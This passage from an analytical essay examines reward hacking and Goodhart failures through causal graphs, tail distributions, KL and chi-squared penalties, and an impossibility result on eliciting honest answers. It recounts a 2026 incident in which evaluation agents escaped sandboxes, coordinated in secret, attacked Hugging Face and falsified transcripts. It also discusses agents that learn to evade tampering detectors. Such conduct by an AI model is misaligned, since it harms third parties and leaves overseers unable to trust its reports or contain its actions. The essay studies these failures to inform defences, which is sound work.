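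The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the disagreement probe was the best detector but far from perfect, and some simpler methods ranked fakes above real positives. On text properties, the disagreement probe beat the simple methods but stayed well below the probe with true labels. On functions, no detector clearly beat the simple methods.

Roger and colleagues suggest a reason. In the diamond programs and stories, measurements rarely disagree unless something has interfered with them, so disagreement is good evidence of failed tampering. But a program that passes three tests and fails one is usually just wrong. The three noisy sensors have the same problem, since they disagree 27% of the time without any tampering. The functions were also difficult for the models in general, as their poor predictions of the test results show.

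The benchmark used fixed texts, so no AI was trying to evade the detectors. This is a limitation because when Uesato and colleagues penalized an agent for detected tampering, it learned to evade the detector. The "truth" in the stories was also only GPT-4's prediction of what would happen. Roger and colleagues called for experiments in which a model learns to tamper on its own. The coding model of Beigi and colleagues later did so, but that experiment didn't test these probes.

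*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) mentions two later lines of work. Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested ways to extract knowledge from language models that researchers had deliberately made to hide it. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain activations in words.

### An impossibility theorem

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would make significant progress towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution but make the difficulty precise with causal influence diagrams. For the vault, such a diagram looks like this:

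diamond → sensors → agent's answer → reward
sensors → evaluator's best guess → reward

The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. The main definitions are:

- A variable is latent for a person or agent who cannot observe it before deciding. The reward can depend only on what the developers observe, so the diamond has no direct arrow to it.
- An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful.
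- An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.
- A training strategy consists of a reward function, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. It is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either.

The first result is that an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if the agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the truth. Developers who could always reward truthful answers would then also be rewarding honesty.

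The second concerns an evaluator whose mistakes the agent can learn to predict. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training cases contain a convincing fake, and the evaluator always labels these "present". An honest agent that recognizes the fakes scores 990, while one that predicts the evaluator's answers scores 1,000. Every robustly capable agent therefore becomes an evaluation simulator, the paper's more general name for a human simulator.

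The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof has three steps:

1. Compare two goals, giving the most probable true answer and matching the evaluator. In training they always favour the same answers.
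2. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, so the strategy may produce it.
3. Where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer even though it knows the right one.

Two goals fit the same behaviour here, just as the three causal graphs fit the same data. The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim than the theorem, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. A learning algorithm that uses only behaviour can still favour some agents over others that behave identically in training.

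### What a practical method could change

Indifference is the most promising assumption to drop. A method could use the agent's internal calculations as well as its answers, as the penalties on reporters and the disagreement probe do. Research into which agents a learning algorithm tends to produce could also help, even if the algorithm stayed the same, because the definition of indifference refers to what the developers know.

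Developers can also reduce the number of situations in which the evaluator is wrong by directly observing what they previously had to infer. Neptune was a latent variable for astronomers, who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Opening the vault and testing the diamond likewise turns a latent variable into an observed one. Developers could then train on the cases they have checked, or use the agent only where they can check its answers. This does not help with questions that nobody can check, where people most need the agent's knowledge.

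A developer may also accept a small risk instead of demanding certainty. She would then need evidence about how often the agent is dishonest, but she can't easily tell whether it is being dishonest in the cases that matter.

Dropping some of the other assumptions would not help. The first two results require that the agent's answer affect only its reward, but the impossibility proof does not. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables and agree on what each question means. If an agent's model contained nothing corresponding to "diamond", it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer.

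## Noise, tails and the strength of optimization

A causal graph can show how a proxy might fail, but not how soon or how badly. This is true even of a graph with no side path, where the goal and an independent error both cause the proxy:

goal → proxy ← error

Let the proxy score be M = G + N, where G is the goal value and N is the error. If G and N are independent and both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean of G among cases with M = c is c/2. The expected goal value is 2 for a score of 4, and 5 for a score of 10. On average, half of a high score is error, which is regressional failure, but a higher score always means a higher expected goal value. With a different distribution of errors, very high scores can provide almost no information about G, even if the causal graph is the same.

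### Three kinds of error

Suppose half of a university's researchers do good work (G = 1) and half do ordinary work (G = 0). Each researcher's score is G plus a random error, and a committee promotes everyone with a score above a threshold t. Good researchers need an error above t − 1, and ordinary ones need an error above t. The share of promoted researchers who are good depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The table shows this share for three error distributions: a normal with variance 1, an exponential where the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), and a power law where that chance is 1/x³ and every error is at least 1.

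| Threshold | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A normal error above 5 is about 110 times rarer than one above 4, so ordinary researchers rarely pass a threshold of 5. Under the power law, an error above 100 is only 3% less likely than one above 99, so being good hardly improves a researcher's chance of passing a threshold of 100. In that case, the committee does best with a threshold of 2, which promotes 56% of the candidates.

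A stronger search allows a higher threshold. A one-in-a-million score is about 5.6 with normal errors and about 100 with the power law. A search that reaches this score finds someone who is almost certainly good if the errors are normal, but someone with only slightly more than a 50% chance of being good if they follow the power law.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference by comparing the likelihood of different ways to reach a high total. If G and the error N are normally distributed, their joint probability density falls as e^(−(G² + N²)/2). For a total of 10, the exponent is −25 if each contributes 5 and −50 if one contributes all 10, so the even split is much more likely. If each density falls as e^(−√x) instead, the exponents are −4.5 for the even split and −3.2 for 10 and 0. One of the two then supplies nearly the whole total, and it is usually the error if the error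 has the heavier tail.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for independent G and N. The expected goal returns to its ordinary average as the threshold rises if:

- the goal has a finite mean;
- the error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it;
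- the chance of a goal value above t, multiplied by t^p for some p greater than 1, becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t.

In contrast, the expected goal rises without limit if the goal has a finite mean but no maximum and if, as t grows, errors above t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t.

Even in the bad case, selection does no worse than choosing at random. If the error is independent of the goal, a higher goal value can only make it easier to pass the threshold.

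### Weak, strong and benign

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between M and G among the top cases in the same model. They call Goodhart's law "weak" if this correlation falls to about zero, so further optimization is useless, and "strong" if it becomes negative.

The correlation can become negative because power-law errors that pass a higher bar also exceed it by more on average. With a threshold of 10 in the example, promoted ordinary researchers have errors of at least 10, which average 15. Promoted good researchers have errors of at least 9, which average 13.5, so their average score is 14.5, lower than the ordinary researchers' average of 15.

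For a goal with an upper limit and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all cases. If ρ is 0.99, the committee should promote at least 14% of candidates. To select the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.99, their formula implies that the proxy stays informative until the committee is choosing about one candidate in 50 billion. One therefore can't infer much from a correlation about how hard one can optimize without also knowing the tails.

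The 14% rule is too strict if the goal also has a heavy tail. In one example where both the goal and the error follow power laws, harm begins only at about one case in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation among the top cases approaches 1, because the most extreme scores come from extreme goal values.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use some of the same labels differently:

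| As selection gets stricter | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation fades, but the goal keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Goal levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Goal rises, then falls back to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Goal falls to its minimum | Infinite, if there is no minimum | Strong |

The papers also define the discrepancy with opposite signs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define it as the proxy minus the goal, while Majka and El-Mhamdi define it as the goal minus the proxy, although the later paper's results use the earlier paper's definition. The sign matters because reversing it turns overestimates into underestimates, and only a heavy tail of overestimates causes the problem here.

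### Errors that depend on the goal

Strict selection can be worse than choosing at random when the error depends on the goal. Suppose the errors in researchers' scores are normally distributed for good researchers and follow a power law for ordinary ones. If the threshold for promotion is high, almost everyone promoted is ordinary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter, because the error has a heavier tail when the goal is worse, even though its mean and variance are the same at every value of the goal.

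When the size of the error depends on the goal, as in M = G + s(G)·U, the causal graph is the same as for M = G + U.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that dependence is less of a problem when G and N are jointly normal. If G has variance a, N has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. So if the two are positively correlated to begin with, the goal keeps rising.

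Their second example has a goal that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and power-law errors that tend to be large when the goal is small. The goal falls towards 0, its minimum. They report that it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, but they compare tails at the same threshold, which fewer cases pass when the tail is lighter. This is why the result seems to contradict the earlier ones. If one instead selects the same small fraction of cases, their formulas give about the same expected goal for every tail, roughly 0.01 for the top 1%.

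Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and Thomas's paper gives an example where the goal G is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when G is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the expected goal would be a fifth of the score and would rise without limit. Removing the error outside that range makes the measurement more accurate but the result worse, because far more high scores then come from a large error than from a large G. The paper gives the limit of the expected goal as 0. I think it should be 1, because a high score requires a smaller error when G is near 1 than when G is near −1, but in both cases the expected goal no longer rises without limit.

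### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train language models with RLHF usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probabilities P of all possible answers with the old ones Q:

KL = Σ P·log(P/Q)

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, a new model can raise its average reward as much as it likes while keeping this divergence as close to zero as it likes. It only has to give very highly rewarded answers slightly more often. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³:

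| Rewards that the new model favours | Old chance | New chance | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If rewards were normal with variance 1, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5. In the second row, 99.999% of the answers come from the same distribution as before, so if the huge rewards are errors, users get almost no benefit from the training.

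The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to make both the reward and the divergence large, which could still improve quality. They think failure is more likely if developers cap the divergence or if extra reward stops counting beyond some point.

A KL penalty works better when errors are independent of the goal and have light tails. The best model under the penalty multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by e^(M/β), up to a constant, where β is the strength of the penalty. Since the proxy M is the goal G plus the error N, this factor splits into e^(G/β) and e^(N/β). Because G and N are independent, the distribution of G shifts as it would without error, and its average rises as the penalty gets weaker.

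To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a language model with Starling. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Giving the best of these strings as the answer 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35.

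These tests suggest light tails, but neither sampling nor a limited search can rule out rare strings with enormous rewards. Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues found that strong optimization eventually lowered the gold score, though it fell less steeply with larger reward models and more training data. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it fell because the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. For example, the answers with the most inflated scores may have features that people dislike.

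A reward function with an upper limit would prevent the heavy-tail failure. In the university example, if a committee counted every score above 2 as a 2 and promoted everyone with that score, 89% of those promoted would be good researchers. But the limit can also make the reward differ from the real goal. Capped rewards would give a stock-trading program no incentive to increase very large gains or reduce very large losses.

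### Corners and early stopping

The goal can also rise and then fall without any noise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains this with geometry. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and the goal and the proxy each increase at a constant rate in a fixed direction. An optimizer that starts inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, the goal rises too. When the optimizer hits a face, it has to move along it, and this new direction may lower the goal.

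For example, a researcher writes x thin papers and y good ones. The proxy is x + y and the goal is y. A thin paper takes one month and a good one takes two, and she has three months. Starting from nothing, she raises the proxy fastest by increasing x and y equally:

| Stage | Thin papers | Good papers | Proxy | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
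| Proxy at its maximum | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If thin papers took two months and good ones took one, she would end up writing only good papers. The causal graph and the angle between goal and proxy would be the same, but the side path would do no harm.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such drops occur in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and worlds with random rules. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization became stronger. The effect can therefore occur in cases that weren't designed to produce it, but the percentage is little evidence of how often it occurs with proxies that people design.

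They also give a rule for when to stop, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the true reward and the proxy. The optimizer stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the researcher's case, the angle is 45 degrees and this threshold is 1. She gains 1.41 per unit of distance until her time runs out and 0.45 after that, so she stops with one paper of each kind.

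The rule prevented a drop in every experiment. But it allows for every goal within the angle θ, so it often stops too soon, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the protection may fail completely.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. If the true reward falls from its peak but stays above the base policy's level, the fall is a Goodhart drop in Karwowski and colleagues' sense but not hacking by this definition.

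In one simulation, a few self-driving cars are meant to improve traffic made up mostly of human drivers. The true reward is shorter journeys, and the proxy is higher average speed. The other simulations cover pandemic policy, blood glucose control, RLHF and a small gridworld. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy broke the correlation and pushed the true reward below its starting level.

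Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of (new frequency − old frequency)²/old frequency. They apply it to how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, whereas the usual penalty in RLHF compares only the choice of actions. Dividing by the old frequency makes the penalty very large when the policy favours rare events. The two models in the KL table would have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, so both would receive a large penalty.

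Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the policy raises the proxy by m, the true reward rises by at least

r·m − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²)

Both rewards are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy from the base policy. Suppose the correlation r between the two rewards is 0.9 and the proxy gain m is 0.5. If χ² is 0.29, the true reward rises by at least 0.36. If the same proxy gain requires a larger policy change, with a χ² of 1.25, the guaranteed rise is only 0.01. With that larger change and an r of 0.4, the true reward could fall by up to 0.72.

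Liu and colleagues trained policies in the same five kinds of environment, with values of r from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. Their policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier method, which is unsurprising because their method optimizes the worst case directly. The policies also stayed competitive on the true reward, a more useful result because it suggests that the extra caution sacrificed little true reward. A version of the method based on the assumption that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on other features.

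### What a graph adds to the numbers

These penalties treat unfamiliar behaviour as risky whatever its causes. A nail factory that doubles its machines may be as far from its past behaviour as one that halves the size of its nails, but the nail count is a reliable measure of useful output only in the first case. A causal graph can justify a large change that a statistical penalty would forbid.

If the graph has a linear measure and no side path, the measure still ranks actions correctly by their expected results when the errors have heavy tails, as long as the mean error is finite. Heavy tails become a problem when an optimizer picks whatever got the highest single measurement. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests averaging many independent evaluations. With the 1/x³ tail, averaging ten makes extreme errors about 100 times rarer, but the tail keeps its shape, so a strong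 enough search will still find extreme errors. The median of three evaluations would be more robust, because it is badly wrong only if at least two of them are.

Tails measured before optimization may also not apply afterwards. The post warns that its model treats optimization as selection from a fixed set of cases. Another commenter imagines people who rate research partly by its source, which an AI cannot change. An AI that still gets top ratings must compensate in some other way, so its papers will differ from the highly rated papers of the past. The old relation between ratings and quality may then fail, even if the old errors had light tails.

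## Agents that act outside the drawn graph

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to retrieve a secret piece of data to prove that it exploited the weakness. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to cut it off from the internet and other agents. Some agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these agents communicated through unauthorized channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure.

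### The assumed graph and the open paths

The evaluators wanted to know whether an agent could exploit the weakness, which was the goal. The proxy was the score. They assumed roughly this graph:

agent's work → working exploit → secret data → score

If this were the whole graph, the score would be a safe descendant of the goal, with no side path. But the agents also needed to install software, and OpenAI gave them a shared service for that purpose. The service opened other paths:

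agent's work → shared service → other agents
agent's work → shared service → internet → Hugging Face

The evaluation relied on at least three arrows being absent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened to each:

| Arrow assumed absent | What METR found |
| --- | --- |
| From one agent to another | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
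| From an agent to outside companies | About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| From an agent to the record of its own actions | About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages |

METR did not see the agents find a general way around the scorer in the period it studied, so the attack may never have raised the proxy. The main damage was to Hugging Face's security, which was not in the evaluation's graph.

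Many of the agents had an impossible task. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. When an agent cannot succeed by the intended path, its best option is another path, even one with a small chance of success.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI writes that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to compute the secret data, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented this check. METR's evidence is more detailed on this point, though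 its staff had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts.

If METR is right, the agents attacked another company partly because of an arrow that existed only in their model of the test. An incentive analysis of the true graph would miss this, because it assumes the agent already acts optimally. Telling the agents how the scorer worked might have prevented the attack, but it would also have shown them that they could submit the computed answers and pass.

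### Why acting does not redraw the graph

An intervention on a node replaces only that node's equation. It can remove the arrows into the node but can't create an arrow between two other variables, so opening a channel to one another did not mean that the agents rewired the graph.

Suppose that an agent's score is

M = G + S·B

where B is what the other agents know, and S is 1 if the agent has opened a channel to them and 0 otherwise. While every agent leaves S at 0, B has no effect on M, and even a million test runs would show no connection. Once an agent sets S to 1, an arrow from B to M seems to appear. But the equation has not changed. M always depended on both S and B, so a correct graph needed both arrows from the start. This supports Mateusz's side of the earlier dispute.

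Some researchers use the word "intervention" more broadly. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), a "soft" intervention replaces a variable's equation with another, which may give the variable new causes. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) also allows interventions that add or remove variables. These operations describe changes that someone makes from outside the model. If the agent itself can make such a change, the graph must include it as one of the agent's possible actions.

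### Nodes for the rules themselves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes such changes systematically by giving every equation its own node, called a mechanism node. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism node that determines how the variable depends on its other causes. Arrows can also run from one mechanism node to another.

Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it chooses right, and 30% if it chooses left. If someone changes the rule so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it will choose left instead. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to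 the mechanism for the mouse's choice. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy in this way if their actions influenced the world differently.

Mechanism nodes show why the recommender that maximizes predicted clicks can still favour posts that change its users when its developers train the prediction model on old click records. The mechanisms are then connected:

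how posts change opinions → how the site predicts clicks → the recommender's policy

A different training method would remove the first arrow but leave the ordinary diagram the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the usual incentive test is trustworthy only if no mechanism other than the agents' own decision rules has incoming arrows.

A diagram can also leave out an agent. In actor-critic learning, the critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. One plausible diagram treats only the critic as an agent, whose aim is to make accurate estimates. Neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's estimates to that aim, so the test finds no incentive to influence either. Yet the system as a whole acts to influence both. A diagram that treats the actor and the critic as separate agents avoids this mistake,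 and so does a coarser one that treats the whole system as a single agent.

### Changes that agents can respond to

Mechanism nodes also distinguish a change that comes before the agents choose their policies from one that comes afterwards. Consider a firm that uses an automated system to hire workers. It gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. These payoffs come from an example that Mishra and colleagues use. Suppose that 20% of applicants are hard workers, that only they have degrees, and that the firm hires everyone with a degree. It gains 0.6 per applicant on average. Now the government gives everyone a degree:

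| The firm's response | Average result per applicant |
| --- | --- |
| It doesn't know and keeps hiring everyone with a degree | −1.0 |
| It knows and hires nobody | −0.2 |

The same intervention on degrees has different effects because the firm's decision rule also changes in the second case. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to settings where only some agents know of a change.

Closing a side path removes the behaviour if the agent's policy stays fixed, but an agent that can adapt may look for another path. The developer therefore also has to predict the new policy.

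### Where the mechanisms stop

Adding mechanism nodes turns a changeable rule into a variable, as with the reward parameters in the gridworld. But another rule determines the new variable's value. Suppose a file determines how a test computes its scores. The modeller adds a node for the file, then another for the password that protects it. Someone can reset the password, so that person needs a node too, and an agent might be able to persuade them.

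In the framework Mishra and colleagues use, the nodes that determine how chance and utility variables behave have no mechanism nodes of their own, so the modeller stops after one level. An agent that can change what the modeller has fixed at that level is again acting outside the graph. A complete physical description of the world would in principle end the regress, because it would include every change anyone could make, but in practice the modeller has to stop earlier and show that the agent can't change anything beyond that point.

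Another objection, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), is that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism nodes, and their procedure finds an agent in only one version. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes. This is a serious problem for a definition of agency, but it matters less for finding side paths, because an arrow from the agent to the scoring file is dangerous whether or not the file counts as a mechanism.

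### Absent arrows and long searches

A proof that an agent has no incentive to influence X relies on the graph having no path from the decision through X to the utility, so one overlooked arrow can invalidate it. Overlooked arrows do not undermine the opposite conclusion in this way, because adding an arrow never removes an existing path.

Most of the assumptions in a causal graph are about which arrows are absent. With 20 variables in a fixed order, 190 arrows are possible, so drawing only 30 means assuming that the other 160 don't exist. If each of those 160 assumptions had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 15%. Many errors would be harmless, but the calculation also leaves out every variable that nobody thought to include.

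As with the plans for the vault, a long search makes rare exceptions much more likely to matter. Suppose that each of 1,000 independent plans has a 0.1% chance of using an unmodelled route to the proxy. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%:

| Chance for each plan | 100 plans | 1,000 plans | 10,000 plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

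Making the search ten times longer therefore cancels the benefit of making the graph ten times more reliable. This assumes the plans are independent. If the 1,000 plans were minor variations on ten ideas, and each idea either worked or failed as a whole, the chance would be only 1%. An optimizer also will not use an unmodelled route if the intended one raises the proxy more.

Communication changes how many agents can use a route, but not the chance that someone finds one. If 1,000 agents each try one plan and keep the result to themselves, an average of one agent finds a route. If they share what they find, there is a 63% chance that all of them can use a route, so the average number who can use one rises to 632. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

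### Variables that are too coarse

Even a graph with every relevant variable can be misleading if a variable combines things with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) call interventions on such variables ambiguous, and discuss the example of total cholesterol. Suppose that T = L + H, where L is a kind of cholesterol that raises the risk of heart disease and H is one that lowers it:

R = L − H

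Lowering T by 1 reduces the risk by 1 if L falls, but increases it by 1 if H falls. So do(T = t) has no single effect on R until someone specifies how to change T.

The ambiguity is not visible in old records. If L and H are independent, with variances of 4 and 1, the best-fitting line predicts that risk falls by 0.6 for each one-unit fall in T. But a clinic that earns a bonus for lowering total cholesterol might find that H is cheaper to reduce. The proxy would then improve while the patients got worse, without anyone falsifying a measurement.

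Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables they know how to measure and set. They also advise against variables whose values can contradict one another. This excludes a graph with T, L and H as separate nodes, because L = 3 and H = 2 rule out T = 6.

"Internet access" was a coarse variable of this kind in the OpenAI evaluation. The agents had no direct connection, but some could reach the internet indirectly through the shared service. Someone who set an "internet access" node to "none" would have had to specify that this included indirect connections.

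### An agent inside its own model

A causal influence diagram separates the agent's decision from the world it acts on, but real agents are part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call them embedded agents and contrast them with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controls.

An embedded agent can't store a complete model of its world, because the world contains the agent, its model and much else. Its graph must leave things out, as the designer's does. Its memory, program and records are also objects that it or other agents may be able to change. The OpenAI agents that tried to alter their transcripts were acting on something a diagram would treat as part of the fixed boundary between agent and environment.

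If 1,000 agents run the same model, they share one learned policy, so a weakness in that policy can affect all of them at once. A diagram that gives each agent its own decision node may show their choices as independent. A shared mechanism node would represent the common cause.

Even the utility node may be wrong. In METR's investigation, some agents took part in experiments because the results would help other agents, even though taking part was likely to make them fail their own tasks. A diagram in which each agent maximizes only its own score can't explain this behavior.

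### Exact relations between variables

Causal graphs also have trouble when some variables are exact functions of others. Take a student's two exam marks, X, their average, Y, and a prize, Z, that depends on the average and some luck:

X → Y → Z

Once we know the average (Y), knowing the separate marks (X) doesn't help us predict the prize (Z) any better. The graph represents this independence, since all influence from X to Z passes through Y. But once we know both marks, knowing the average doesn't help us predict the prize any better either, because we can already calculate the average from the marks. The graph does not represent this second independence, because Y still has an arrow to Z. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves that no causal graph can represent exactly the independences in such a case.

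This matters when a program infers the arrows from data. If it removes the connection between two variables whenever they are independent given some other variable, it may disconnect the prize from both the marks and the average. Proxies often have this form, since many scores are averages or totals.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose replacing the graph with a list of independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable is a function of these factors. The history of a variable, before anyone has observed anything, is the smallest set of factors that determines it. With two coin tosses as the factors, for example:

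| Variable | History |
| --- | --- |
| Result of the first toss | First toss |
| Result of the second toss | Second toss |
| Total number of heads | Both tosses |

Variables with no factors in common are structurally independent, which means they stay independent however biased the coins are. By contrast, whether the two coins match is independent of the first toss only if the second coin is exactly fair. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, seeing heads on the first toss makes a match slightly more likely.

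One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's history, so the first toss comes before the total. Garrabrant and colleagues extend these definitions to cases where we have observed something. They prove that two variables are structurally independent, given a third, exactly when they are independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. This generalizes a standard theorem about causal graphs.

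In such a model, total cholesterol and its two parts can appear side by side. But the main results concern independence and order rather than interventions, so a clinic cannot use them to predict what will happen when it lowers the total. The modeller must still choose the factors, and leaving out a relevant one causes the same problems as leaving out a node.

### Enforcing the graph

The best defence of fixed graphs is that a designer can use them as specifications, with each absent arrow a requirement that engineers must enforce. In the OpenAI evaluation, drawing the shared service as a node would have shown that isolating each agent was not enough. OpenAI now plans to run high-risk code in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, and to isolate or remove services that could be used to bypass them.

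Layers protect well only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers fails against 1% of plans. If the failures are independent, one plan in a million gets through all three, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 plans succeeds is 0.1%. But if 0.1% of plans exploit a flaw that disables all three layers, that chance rises to 63%. Engineers therefore need to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared password or a service that every layer depends on.

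An isolated agent must still be able to do its work. OpenAI provided the shared service because agents needed software, and many useful agents need far more access than that. The alternative is to make agents less likely to use the paths that isolation leaves open. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. If the chance of failure per plan fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 plans would fall from 63% to 1%, though a long enough search would raise it back to 63%.

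### Justifying a coarse graph

Another reply is that a graph does not need every detail. Researchers in causal abstraction use separate causal models for the detailed and coarse levels, and define how one translates into the other. For example, the temperature of a gas depends on the energy of its individual particles, but engineers can usually predict what heating the gas will do without tracking each particle.

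This works only if every detailed way of setting a coarse variable has nearly the same effect on the outcomes that matter. Temperature usually meets this condition because collisions spread the energy among the particles, but total cholesterol does not. The condition has to hold for the changes the optimizer can make, which may be very different from those in past data. Even if it holds for 99.9% of the detailed ways to raise a proxy, a long search may find an exception.

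A more detailed graph is not necessarily safer to rely on. In the actor-critic example, the coarse graph with a single agent showed an incentive that did not appear in a more detailed but incorrect graph. Comparing graphs at several levels of detail is a useful check, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

### Revising the graph after tests

Developers can also start with an incomplete graph, test the system and add the paths that agents find. This requires them to notice those paths and act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's own account gives the sequence:

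- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the shared service.
- On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board. They advised that stopping the evaluation was not necessary.
- On 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken control of the service, OpenAI closed the routes it had found.
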